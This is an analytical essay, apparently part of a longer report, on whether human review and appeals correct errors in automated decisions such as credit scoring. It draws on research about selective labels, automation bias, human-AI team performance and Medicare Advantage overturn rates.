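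Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, identified a problem with Shavell's model, which assumes that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial. If only wronged people appeal, the appeal itself proves there was an error, and a judge could reverse the decision without reviewing the case. But once judges did that, everybody would appeal. Shavell answered that teachers of civil procedure would consider it unseemly, and perhaps an error, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for reversal. Loan officers have no such convention. An officer under pressure to clear a backlog might well start approving everyone who complains, and the lender would then learn nothing from the reversals.

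Shavell also argued, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions in the first place. When a model makes the decision, the threat can instead affect the people who built or bought it, provided that the lender traces reversals back to them. The threat could also make decisions worse, if developers test less carefully because they expect appeals to catch the errors they miss.

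### Selective labels

People who object know that a record is false or that an official has misread a rule, but usually neither they nor the lender knows whether the model is wrong about the risk of lending to people like them.

Write X for the features the lender records about an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan, and A = 1 if the lender approves it. The lender wants to know

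P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of default given the features. Its records contain outcomes only for borrowers, so the most they can show is

P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1),

the probability of default given the features and approval. The two are equal if approval depends only on X and the lender approves at least some people with every combination of features. The equality fails if approval also depends on something relevant that the lender didn't record. And if the lender refuses everyone with certain features, its records contain no outcomes for them at all. The model then has to extrapolate from other people.

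Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 30% for 100 refused applicants with similar files, and the true risk is 10%. If the lender refuses all 100, it sees no outcomes that could contradict the estimate, so the estimate stays at 30%. Now suppose reviewers override 50 of the refusals, and their choices are unrelated to who will repay. The model predicts about 15 defaults among these 50 applicants, but the lender sees about five. If the risk were 30%, a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the developers can discard the estimate.

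The lender can't yet replace the model's estimate with a precise one, because five defaults in 50 loans are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The lender would have learned very little from ten overrides. It would have seen perhaps one default where the model implied three, and even if the model were right, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing one or fewer.

The data also cost money. At €400 earned on each repaid loan and €4,000 lost on each default, the lender loses €2,000 on the 50 loans. It would have lost €46,000 if the model's 30% estimate had been right. The corrected figure of 10% still doesn't justify approving everyone in the group on the old terms, because the lender breaks even when one borrower in eleven defaults, or about 9%. But a slightly higher interest rate would make the group worth lending to at a 10% risk, though not at 30%.

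In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) used a simulation to show that retraining on new records doesn't solve the problem. Their simulated lender retrained its model over twelve rounds, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers began by deleting from the training data all its members who would have repaid. In their main set-up, the lender then approved none of the group's applicants in any round, while a lender that started with complete data approved 58.6% of them.

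The damaged model also looked accurate on the lender's own records. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). On the lender's records, the damaged model scored 0.795 and the model with complete data scored 0.779. On the whole population, the damaged model scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777. A developer who tested both models on approved borrowers would have picked the worse one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites similar findings for real lending algorithms, whose accuracy and fairness among approved applicants misrepresent their performance on all applicants.

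Statistical corrections for missing data help only a little. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested methods that guess how refused applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the training data. They could check the results against the whole population of borrowers because they had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which most researchers lack. They concluded that such guesses have only "modest potential" to improve a model. Better estimates of an existing model's performance helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used them to decide how many people to approve.

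*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026) constructs a small example in which every accepted case turns out well, so training on accepted cases alone drives the model's one parameter to the largest value allowed. To avoid this, the paper looks for ways to use the features of rejected people. Their outcomes are still missing, and overriding a rejection is one way to get them.

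### *Error in the Loop*

In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) read the evidence as showing that most human overrides are mistakes, but they argue that these mistakes are still useful. An algorithm has to be updated to stay accurate. If it alone decides who gets parole, its next training set will contain only the people it chose to release, and training on such data can reduce accuracy significantly. When a parole board releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the training set gains a person it would otherwise lack.

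Overrides give a lender more outcomes to learn from only when they turn refusals into approvals. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants. If reviewers overturn 30 refusals, the lender will eventually see 730 outcomes, and the extra 30 will come from the part of the population it knows least about. If reviewers overturn 30 approvals instead, the lender will see only 670 outcomes.

Using data on parole, credit and law school admissions, Copus and colleagues simulated human overrides of an algorithm's refusals and compared the new data with what the algorithm would have generated alone. The overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the new data in all three cases. The researchers therefore propose that humans should be able to override refusals but not approvals. They consider this politically realistic because the public mostly wants a human involved when a machine refuses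 somebody something.

Review on request mostly covers refusals, because refused applicants are the ones who object. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) proposed bringing in human experts through appeals, to reconcile the large number of algorithmic decisions with the public's reluctance to give up human judgement. An officer who reviews every file before the decision can also turn down people the model would have approved, and the lender then never learns whether they would have repaid. But a ban on such overrides could stop the officer from rejecting an application they have noticed is fraudulent.

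The main weakness of the result is that the overrides were simulated, and real reviewers choose whom to approve in ways that may distort the data. Suppose an officer telephones all 100 of the applicants with a true risk of 10% and approves the 50 who sound most secure, of whom 4% will default, while 16% of the other 50 would have. The lender sees two defaults. If the records don't include the officer's impressions, the officer's good choices will mislead the developers, who will conclude that the whole group has a risk of 4%, approve everyone like them, and get more than twice as many defaults as they expected. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the same problem with overrides in the other direction, where lenders reject applicants who have a court judgment against them even though the scorecard would accept them.

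Even careless overrides could help improve an algorithm if they were random, because they would then be ideal training data, drawn from a representative sample of cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. But a judge whose overrides are no more accurate than chance can still favour the same kind of defendant every time, so the sample may not be representative.

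Reviewers may also never reach the people whose outcomes would be most informative. An officer will more readily overturn a score of 590 than one of 400, so the model may never get outcomes for a group it always scores at 400. Simulations have a related limit. Old records contain outcomes only for people whom somebody released, lent to or admitted, so they can't show what would have happened to people whom everyone refused, who may be numerous. In an earlier study of parole, Laqueur and Copus (2024) concluded that many prisoners stayed in prison past their minimum sentence despite posing a low risk to the public.

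Developers can reduce the distortion if officers record their reasons, which the model can then use as a feature. Disagreement between officers, which critics of review complain about, is also useful to developers when outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender assigns files to two officers at random, and one approves half of them while the other approves a fifth. The additional borrowers approved by the lenient officer show how the default rate changes as the lender approves a larger share of applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a formal version of this method, building on studies that compared strict and lenient bail judges.

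### Approving people at random

If random choices make the best data, a lender could approve a small random share of the people its model refuses, instead of using reviewers. Chien and colleagues also simulated this approach. When the lender with incomplete data approved 1% of refused applicants at random, its model's AUC on the whole population rose from 0.671 to 0.738, recovering about 60% of the loss. The approval rate in the excluded group rose from 0% to 14.6%, still far below the 58.6% rate of the lender with complete data.

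They compared it with recourse, which means telling refused applicants which changes would get them approved. Recourse raised AUC to 0.727 and the group's approvals to 41.6%. It works when the suggested changes, such as paying off another debt, make people more likely to repay. In a set-up where applicants could raise their scores without becoming better borrowers, recourse raised AUC only from 0.697 to 0.707, while random approval raised it to 0.763.

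Random approval also costs the lender little if its model is badly wrong. If the lender approves 1% of the 30,000 people it would otherwise refuse each year, it makes 300 loans. If 10% of these borrowers default, it loses €12,000, or €40 for each outcome it observes. Reviewing 600 objections and reversing 150 refusals costs €12,000 in staff time. If 10% of those borrowers also default, the lender loses another €6,000 on the loans, for a total of €120 per outcome. Review does better if the reviewers choose well. With only six defaults among the 150, the lender earns €21,600 after paying the reviewers. But if the model was right and 30% of the randomly approved borrowers default, random approval costs €276,000.

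Neither a lottery nor review on request works well for small groups. If a wrongly refused group makes up 300 of a lender's 30,000 refusals a year, a lottery that approves 1% of refused applicants would give three people in the group a loan. Chien and colleagues point out that a lender could run such a lottery for a very long time before the model changed. Review on request does no better at ordinary rates of objection, because six of the 300 would object and one or two would succeed.

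Lotteries and appeals put different people at risk. A borrower who gets a loan by lottery and defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record, on a loan the lender would otherwise have refused based on its own model. Chien and colleagues worry that people may take the offer as a sign that the lender believes they can repay. Meanwhile, an applicant with an identical file is refused only because they lost the draw, which the lender would find awkward to explain in a letter. In parole, a failed experiment could harm a victim who never agreed to take part. Under review, people who benefit from an override can also default, but they have at least asked for it and made their case. Relying on objections disadvantages people who don't object, including some of the roughly 26 million Americans who, according to Chien and colleagues, can't get credit because they have no credit history and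 can't build a history without credit.

Public benefits agencies rarely need to take such a risk. The law usually settles who qualifies, so an agency can have an expert carefully review a random sample of refusals and learn its error rate without paying anyone who isn't entitled. A lender could do the same to look for false records. Checking 300 refusals at €20 each would cost €6,000 and include people who would never have complained, but it wouldn't show who would repay.

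A lottery does not correct false records. If the woman whose file listed a stranger's missed payment got her loan by chance, the entry would still be there when she applied to the next lender.

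## Do human reviewers correct an algorithm's errors?

Mistaken overrides may give developers useful data, but they don't help the person whose case the reviewer gets wrong. Reviewers improve accuracy only if they can tell which of the algorithm's decisions are wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that policymakers rarely cite evidence for this.

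Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't correct an algorithm's errors. One reason is automation bias. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a loan officer approves a forged application that the model didn't flag. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green gives the example of police in London, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People also reject good advice, often because they have seen the algorithm get something wrong, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

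Green argues that ineffective oversight can also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily if a person seems to be in charge, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, similarly warns that lawmakers who notice a machine's weaknesses tend to simply add a human and expect the strengths of both, when the combination may have the weaknesses of both. Kaminski had earlier supported a right to contest automated decisions in work with Urban.

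### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The same reviewers can follow an algorithm too much in one respect and too little in another, as happened in a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

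One group decided alone. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and the researchers told the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women.

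Yet participants ignored much of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the model every time, but participants with a model earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

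The experiment gave reviewers little chance to do well because they had the same facts as the models and couldn't telephone an applicant or ask for a document. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they were most useful in assessing a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment left out. The researchers estimated that the generic model was about 91% accurate and the fair one about 85%, so participants who overrode the generic model for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less.

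Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Under the law, the judges were supposed to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

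A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whether or not they choose well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. To estimate how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved, they compared strict and lenient judges, who were assigned cases almost at random within each shift. They then extended the trend in misconduct to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score. Among defendants whom the algorithm would have released, they estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8%.

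On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Although 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better. The two groups were similar in experience, politics and leniency, and overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked alike on paper, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These differences suggest that the better judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked, although Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

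These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions.

Judges sometimes make better bail decisions than an algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge. A reviewer's value therefore depends on the algorithm's quality as well as the reviewer's skill.

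Even attentive reviewers may follow an algorithm to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. A loan officer who overturns an algorithm's refusal has no such advice to point to if the borrower defaults, and may therefore uphold refusals they privately doubt.

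### Reviewers who know something the algorithm doesn't

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score of 1 to 20 for most reports, based on public records about the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes wrong scores that the tool produced because it read some of these records as zeros.

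A longer 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines 10,946 reports received after the tool's introduction. The workers took the tool into account, investigating 77% of the highest-risk cases, up from 65% before, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But when the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 70% higher than in comparable cases with a correct score. Those investigations also led more often to help for the family or to the reopening of an earlier case, which suggests that the workers had good reason to override the tool.

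Workers may have been less willing to override the tool when doing so took more effort. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without an investigation. When the flag appeared by mistake, workers investigated more often, and those investigations less often proved necessary. This is consistent with automation bias, but there were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure.

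The workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had investigated the same number of cases in order of the tool's scores, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 15. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, people passed on the generic model's discrimination.

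These results are less certain because the fault was more common in some kinds of case than in others. The workers may have been responding to the kind of case rather than noticing a wrong score. Most of the errors were also small, with only 10% of scores off by more than five points.

Still, the workers had a clear advantage over the professionals in the European experiment, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records in the county's database while the tool was misreading them. A loan officer who reviews an application before the decision, by contrast, may have only the file that the model used.

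Studies of lending also find that people contribute most where the model has the least information. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All used a platform whose model scored their customers and recommended how much credit to allow. Half also received a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount. The payment records and credit scores of these firms' customers later improved more than those of the other firms' customers.

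However, the reduction in credit risk came entirely from private companies about which the model had little data, because they had no public accounts or social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. It increased the risk for customers that several suppliers were competing for, although the firms with the slider also won more future orders. Some of these firms were probably accepting more risk to make a sale, so not every override was an attempt to correct the model. The result is seven years old, and models can now use far more data about small companies.

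More recent evidence from China points in the same direction. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the model's recommendations achieved when they used more "soft" information, such as an impression gained from talking to the owner, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research, the company relied on people alone until 2020 and on the model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then put loan officers back in charge of the final decision. This suggests the company found the officers worth paying for, though other pressures may have contributed to the change.

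*Second Opinions* comes closer to testing human review of decisions a machine has already made. LendingClub, an American online lender, had reviewers check a random selection of borrowers after its algorithm had assessed them. The researchers compared checked and unchecked borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted, but they also raised rates significantly on average. A right to review can therefore make decisions more accurate and still leave many of the people reviewed worse off, though people who ask for a review after a refusal have less to lose.

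Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans assessed by people. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. A lender that sends its hardest cases to people may therefore be giving them the loans they assess worst. However, the underwriters in this experiment assessed the loans themselves rather than checking the algorithm's decisions.

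### Beating the better of the two

Whether human review looks good or bad in a study can depend on the comparison. If an algorithm is right in 85% of cases, a person in 70% and the two together in 80%, they do better together than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. When a law adds a reviewer to a system that would otherwise decide alone, the relevant comparison is with the algorithm.

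*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing differences in standard deviations because the tasks varied. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 when participants had to choose between fixed options, as someone does when approving or refusing a loan.

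Whether adding a person helped depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, less than the AI. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

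These experiments predate most research on language models. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and people checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

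The newer analysis excluded simple predictive models, which many lenders use, so the 2024 figures are probably the better guide to credit scoring. In both analyses, results also varied widely between experiments. The averages give reason to doubt that reviewers help in general, especially where the algorithm predicts better than people, but they can't be used to tell whether a particular group of reviewers helps.

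### The cost of false alarms

An experiment with language models shows why careful reviewers can still make decisions worse. *EduPanel* (2026) tests a system in which three AI agents assess videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, which fits the idea that people find omissions harder to notice. After seeing the system's output, they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the output was wrong and 17% where it was right.

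Most of a good model's decisions are correct, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If a lender's reviewers performed like these experts and reversed every decision they disagreed with, the results for every 1,000 decisions they reviewed would be as follows.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review |
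|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 22 | 95 | 123 |
| 10% | 100 | 44 | 90 | 146 |
| 20% | 200 | 88 | 80 | 192 |
| 30% | 300 | 132 | 70 | 238 |

With these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the model gets more than about 18.5% of decisions wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time would produce fewer errors without review. As models improve, reviewers need a lower false alarm rate to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

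By the same arithmetic, review on request can reduce errors. If people object mainly when they have been wronged, as in Shavell's theory of appeals, contested decisions will be wrong more often than the rest. Suppose that 180 of the lender's 600 contested refusals (30%) are wrong. The same reviewers would correct 79 of them and wrongly reverse 42 others, leaving 143 errors. Reviewing only the complaints would therefore reduce errors, even though the same reviewers would add errors if they had to review every decision.

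This counts every error equally, but the lender would not. If it earns €400 on each repaid loan and loses €4,000 on each default, the 79 corrected refusals would earn it €31,600, while the 42 mistaken approvals would lose it €168,000. The lender would break even, before paying the reviewers, only if they reversed fewer than 2% of the correct refusals. It could reasonably respond by asking for evidence before reversing a refusal, which would favour applicants whose records contain errors over those who only believe they will repay.

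### Time, training and what the reviewer sees first

Reviewers need time to find and use information the algorithm lacks. Earlier experiments summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggest that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on a machine. The contrast between the bail judges and the Allegheny workers fits this, but the two groups also differed in task, training and information. Neither study varied the time per case, so they can't show how much of the difference was due to time.

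The choice between the two kinds of review also matters most for the time reviewers can spend on each case. A lender that reviews only the few refusals people contest can spend far longer on each one than a lender that reviews every decision.

Reviewers may become worse at catching an algorithm's errors as people who learned the work without it leave. Many of the Allegheny workers had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Green makes the related point that automating part of a task can erode the skills people need for the rest. A lender's first reviewers may be former loan officers who assessed thousands of applications unaided, but in ten years its reviewers may be people who have only seen applications with a score attached.

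Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. Professionals interviewed after the European experiment complained that nobody told them how their decisions or the AI's had turned out, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Joint Research Centre's summary of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. In lending, such data arrive slowly because an officer may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults.

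Another possible remedy is to have reviewers form a view before they see the machine's answer, which should make it harder for them simply to agree. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports mixed results from experiments with this. It is also difficult to arrange when somebody contests a decision, because the reviewer already knows that the machine refused the applicant. That would still be true under Colorado's draft rules, which bar automated systems from assisting the reviewer.

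Showing reviewers the reasons for an algorithm's recommendation may help more than hiding the recommendation from them. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu described a field experiment with loan evaluators, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Only some of the evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendations. Those evaluators didn't override the algorithm much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to override, particularly when the factors seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone, wrongly refusing fewer people without approving significantly more bad loans.

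The algorithm in that experiment was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a few cases. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. Lu therefore recommends rules for when people may override a model, which would limit the discretion that many oversight laws are meant to protect.

Research on whether explanations help reviewers is inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation. Both results are averages over many kinds of explanation. A list of factors that lets an officer spot a contradiction may help more than a fluent paragraph that makes a wrong answer sound convincing.

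### Review after a complaint

Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice that people receive before they decide. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The European professionals, the bail judges and the child-welfare workers did the same. LendingClub's reviewers came after the algorithm, but the company selected the borrowers at random, and none of the borrowers had complained. The evidence therefore applies directly to review before a decision and only indirectly to review that someone requests.

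Green expects review on request to fail too, because it begins only after the decision has harmed someone, many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for it, and a remedy can take a long time. He also argues that a reviewer who is bad at judging an algorithm's output will be no better at it after a complaint.

That last argument is weaker than the others, because a complaint can change the question the reviewer has to answer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the right answer now, from prognostic ones, which involve predicting what someone will do. Bail decisions are prognostic, and so is a loan officer's judgment of whether an applicant will repay. But the woman who says that the missed payment belongs to someone else has raised a diagnostic question. The loan officer can compare names, dates of birth and account numbers,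 correct the file and rerun the model. The officer can do this well even if the model is better at predicting defaults.

A reviewer can still get a diagnostic question wrong. Much of the research on automation bias comes from diagnostic work, such as flying aircraft and reading medical tests, where people overlooked evidence available to them. The complaint may help by drawing attention to that evidence. But the European interviews suggest that the reviewer may be reluctant to contradict an employer's system. The professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their company and put its interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

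The evidence is less encouraging for an applicant who disputes the prediction itself. If she asks a person to reconsider the same file without offering anything new, her position is much like that of the applicants in the European experiment. She can't choose her reviewer, though an officer as good as the best tenth of the bail judges might help her.

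## What do appeal records reveal, and do developers learn from them?

Experiments on human review rarely include people who have complained, but health insurers, credit bureaus and social media platforms handle millions of complaints a year. Their records show how many people object, how many succeed and, occasionally, whether anyone fixed the underlying fault. Most of these records mix decisions made by software and by staff, and the best study of whether review improves first decisions covers only human judges. This evidence therefore applies to automated decision systems only by analogy.

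### Overturn rates and error rates

Organisations usually report an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. The people who appeal are not a random sample, so an overturn rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of all decisions were wrong.

Suppose two lenders each refuse 30,000 people a year. Lender A wrongly refuses 300 of them. Its letters give clear reasons, so half of those 300 spot the mistake and object. Only 50 of the other 29,700 object. Lender B wrongly refuses 6,000. Its letters give no reasons, so applicants can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake, and the same share of rightly and wrongly refused applicants object, 2%. Reviewers at both lenders decide every objection correctly.

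| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 (1%) | 6,000 (20%) |
| Objections from wrongly refused people | 150 | 120 |
| Objections from rightly refused people | 50 | 480 |
| Overturn rate | 75% | 20% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody contests | 150 | 5,880 |

Lender B makes twenty times as many mistakes as Lender A, but Lender A has a much higher overturn rate, so a regulator who ranked lenders by overturn rate would punish the one that makes fewer mistakes.

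In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a<sub>w</sub> the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and a<sub>r</sub> the share of rightly refused people who appeal. If reviewers never make mistakes, then

overturn rate = e a<sub>w</sub> / (e a<sub>w</sub> + (1 − e) a<sub>r</sub>).

The overturn rate equals e only if both groups are equally likely to appeal, as at Lender B. Anything that helps people recognise a mistake raises the overturn rate without changing e.

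Reviewers can also change the overturn rate. Suppose 30 of the 50 people who contest correct refusals by Lender A send a new payslip, and the reviewers approve them. The rate rises to 90%, although those 30 refusals were correct given the information the model had. Reviewers who give in to avoid an argument would also raise the rate, and reviewers who upheld every refusal would reduce it to zero.

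### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest full counts. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That works out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so roughly nine in ten refusals stood, mostly because nobody appealed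 them.

If insurers had been wrong as often in the cases nobody appealed as in those people did appeal, they would have wrongly refused about 3.3 million requests. An audit of an earlier year suggests a much lower figure. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of refusals by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the files and concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, according to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed.

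Both figures can be right because people appealed only 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so the reversals amounted to about 6% of all refusals. The audit estimated that 3% of refused requests had met the rules and that insurers had reversed those refusals within three months. This suggests that perhaps half of the reversals concerned refusals that were correct based on the original file. The comparison is rough because the audit covered fewer insurers and missed later reversals. But it fits one of KFF's explanations for the high overturn rate, that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents.

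Insurers may also reverse a refusal for reasons unrelated to the patient's case. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing that review lowers the plan's public star rating. The other large insurance markets have no such automatic step, and insurers there reverse themselves less often. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of contested non-urgent refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the plans that individuals buy on the federal marketplace. The 67% can't be compared with the previous year's 80.7%, because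 it covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

Overturn rates also vary widely by type of care. The inspector general collected figures from 19 insurers on patients who needed further care after a hospital stay in June 2024.

| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
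| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers refused nursing-facility stays least often but lost nearly every appeal about them. They may have judged those requests least accurately, or they may have been more willing to concede a stay that costs about $16,000 than one that costs $43,000. Only checking the refusals that nobody appealed could show which explanation is right.

None of these counts separates refusals by software from refusals by staff. The clearest known link to an algorithm is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processed half of the nursing-facility requests. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it processed and that insurers overturned 97% of those refusals that were appealed. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage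 Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* quotes the health news site STAT as reporting that the company uses artificial intelligence to examine patients' care needs. But naviHealth told STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, that its prediction tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps to plan care. The 97% therefore covers refusals by a company that uses an algorithm, not necessarily refusals by the algorithm, and it is barely above the 95% for all insurers.

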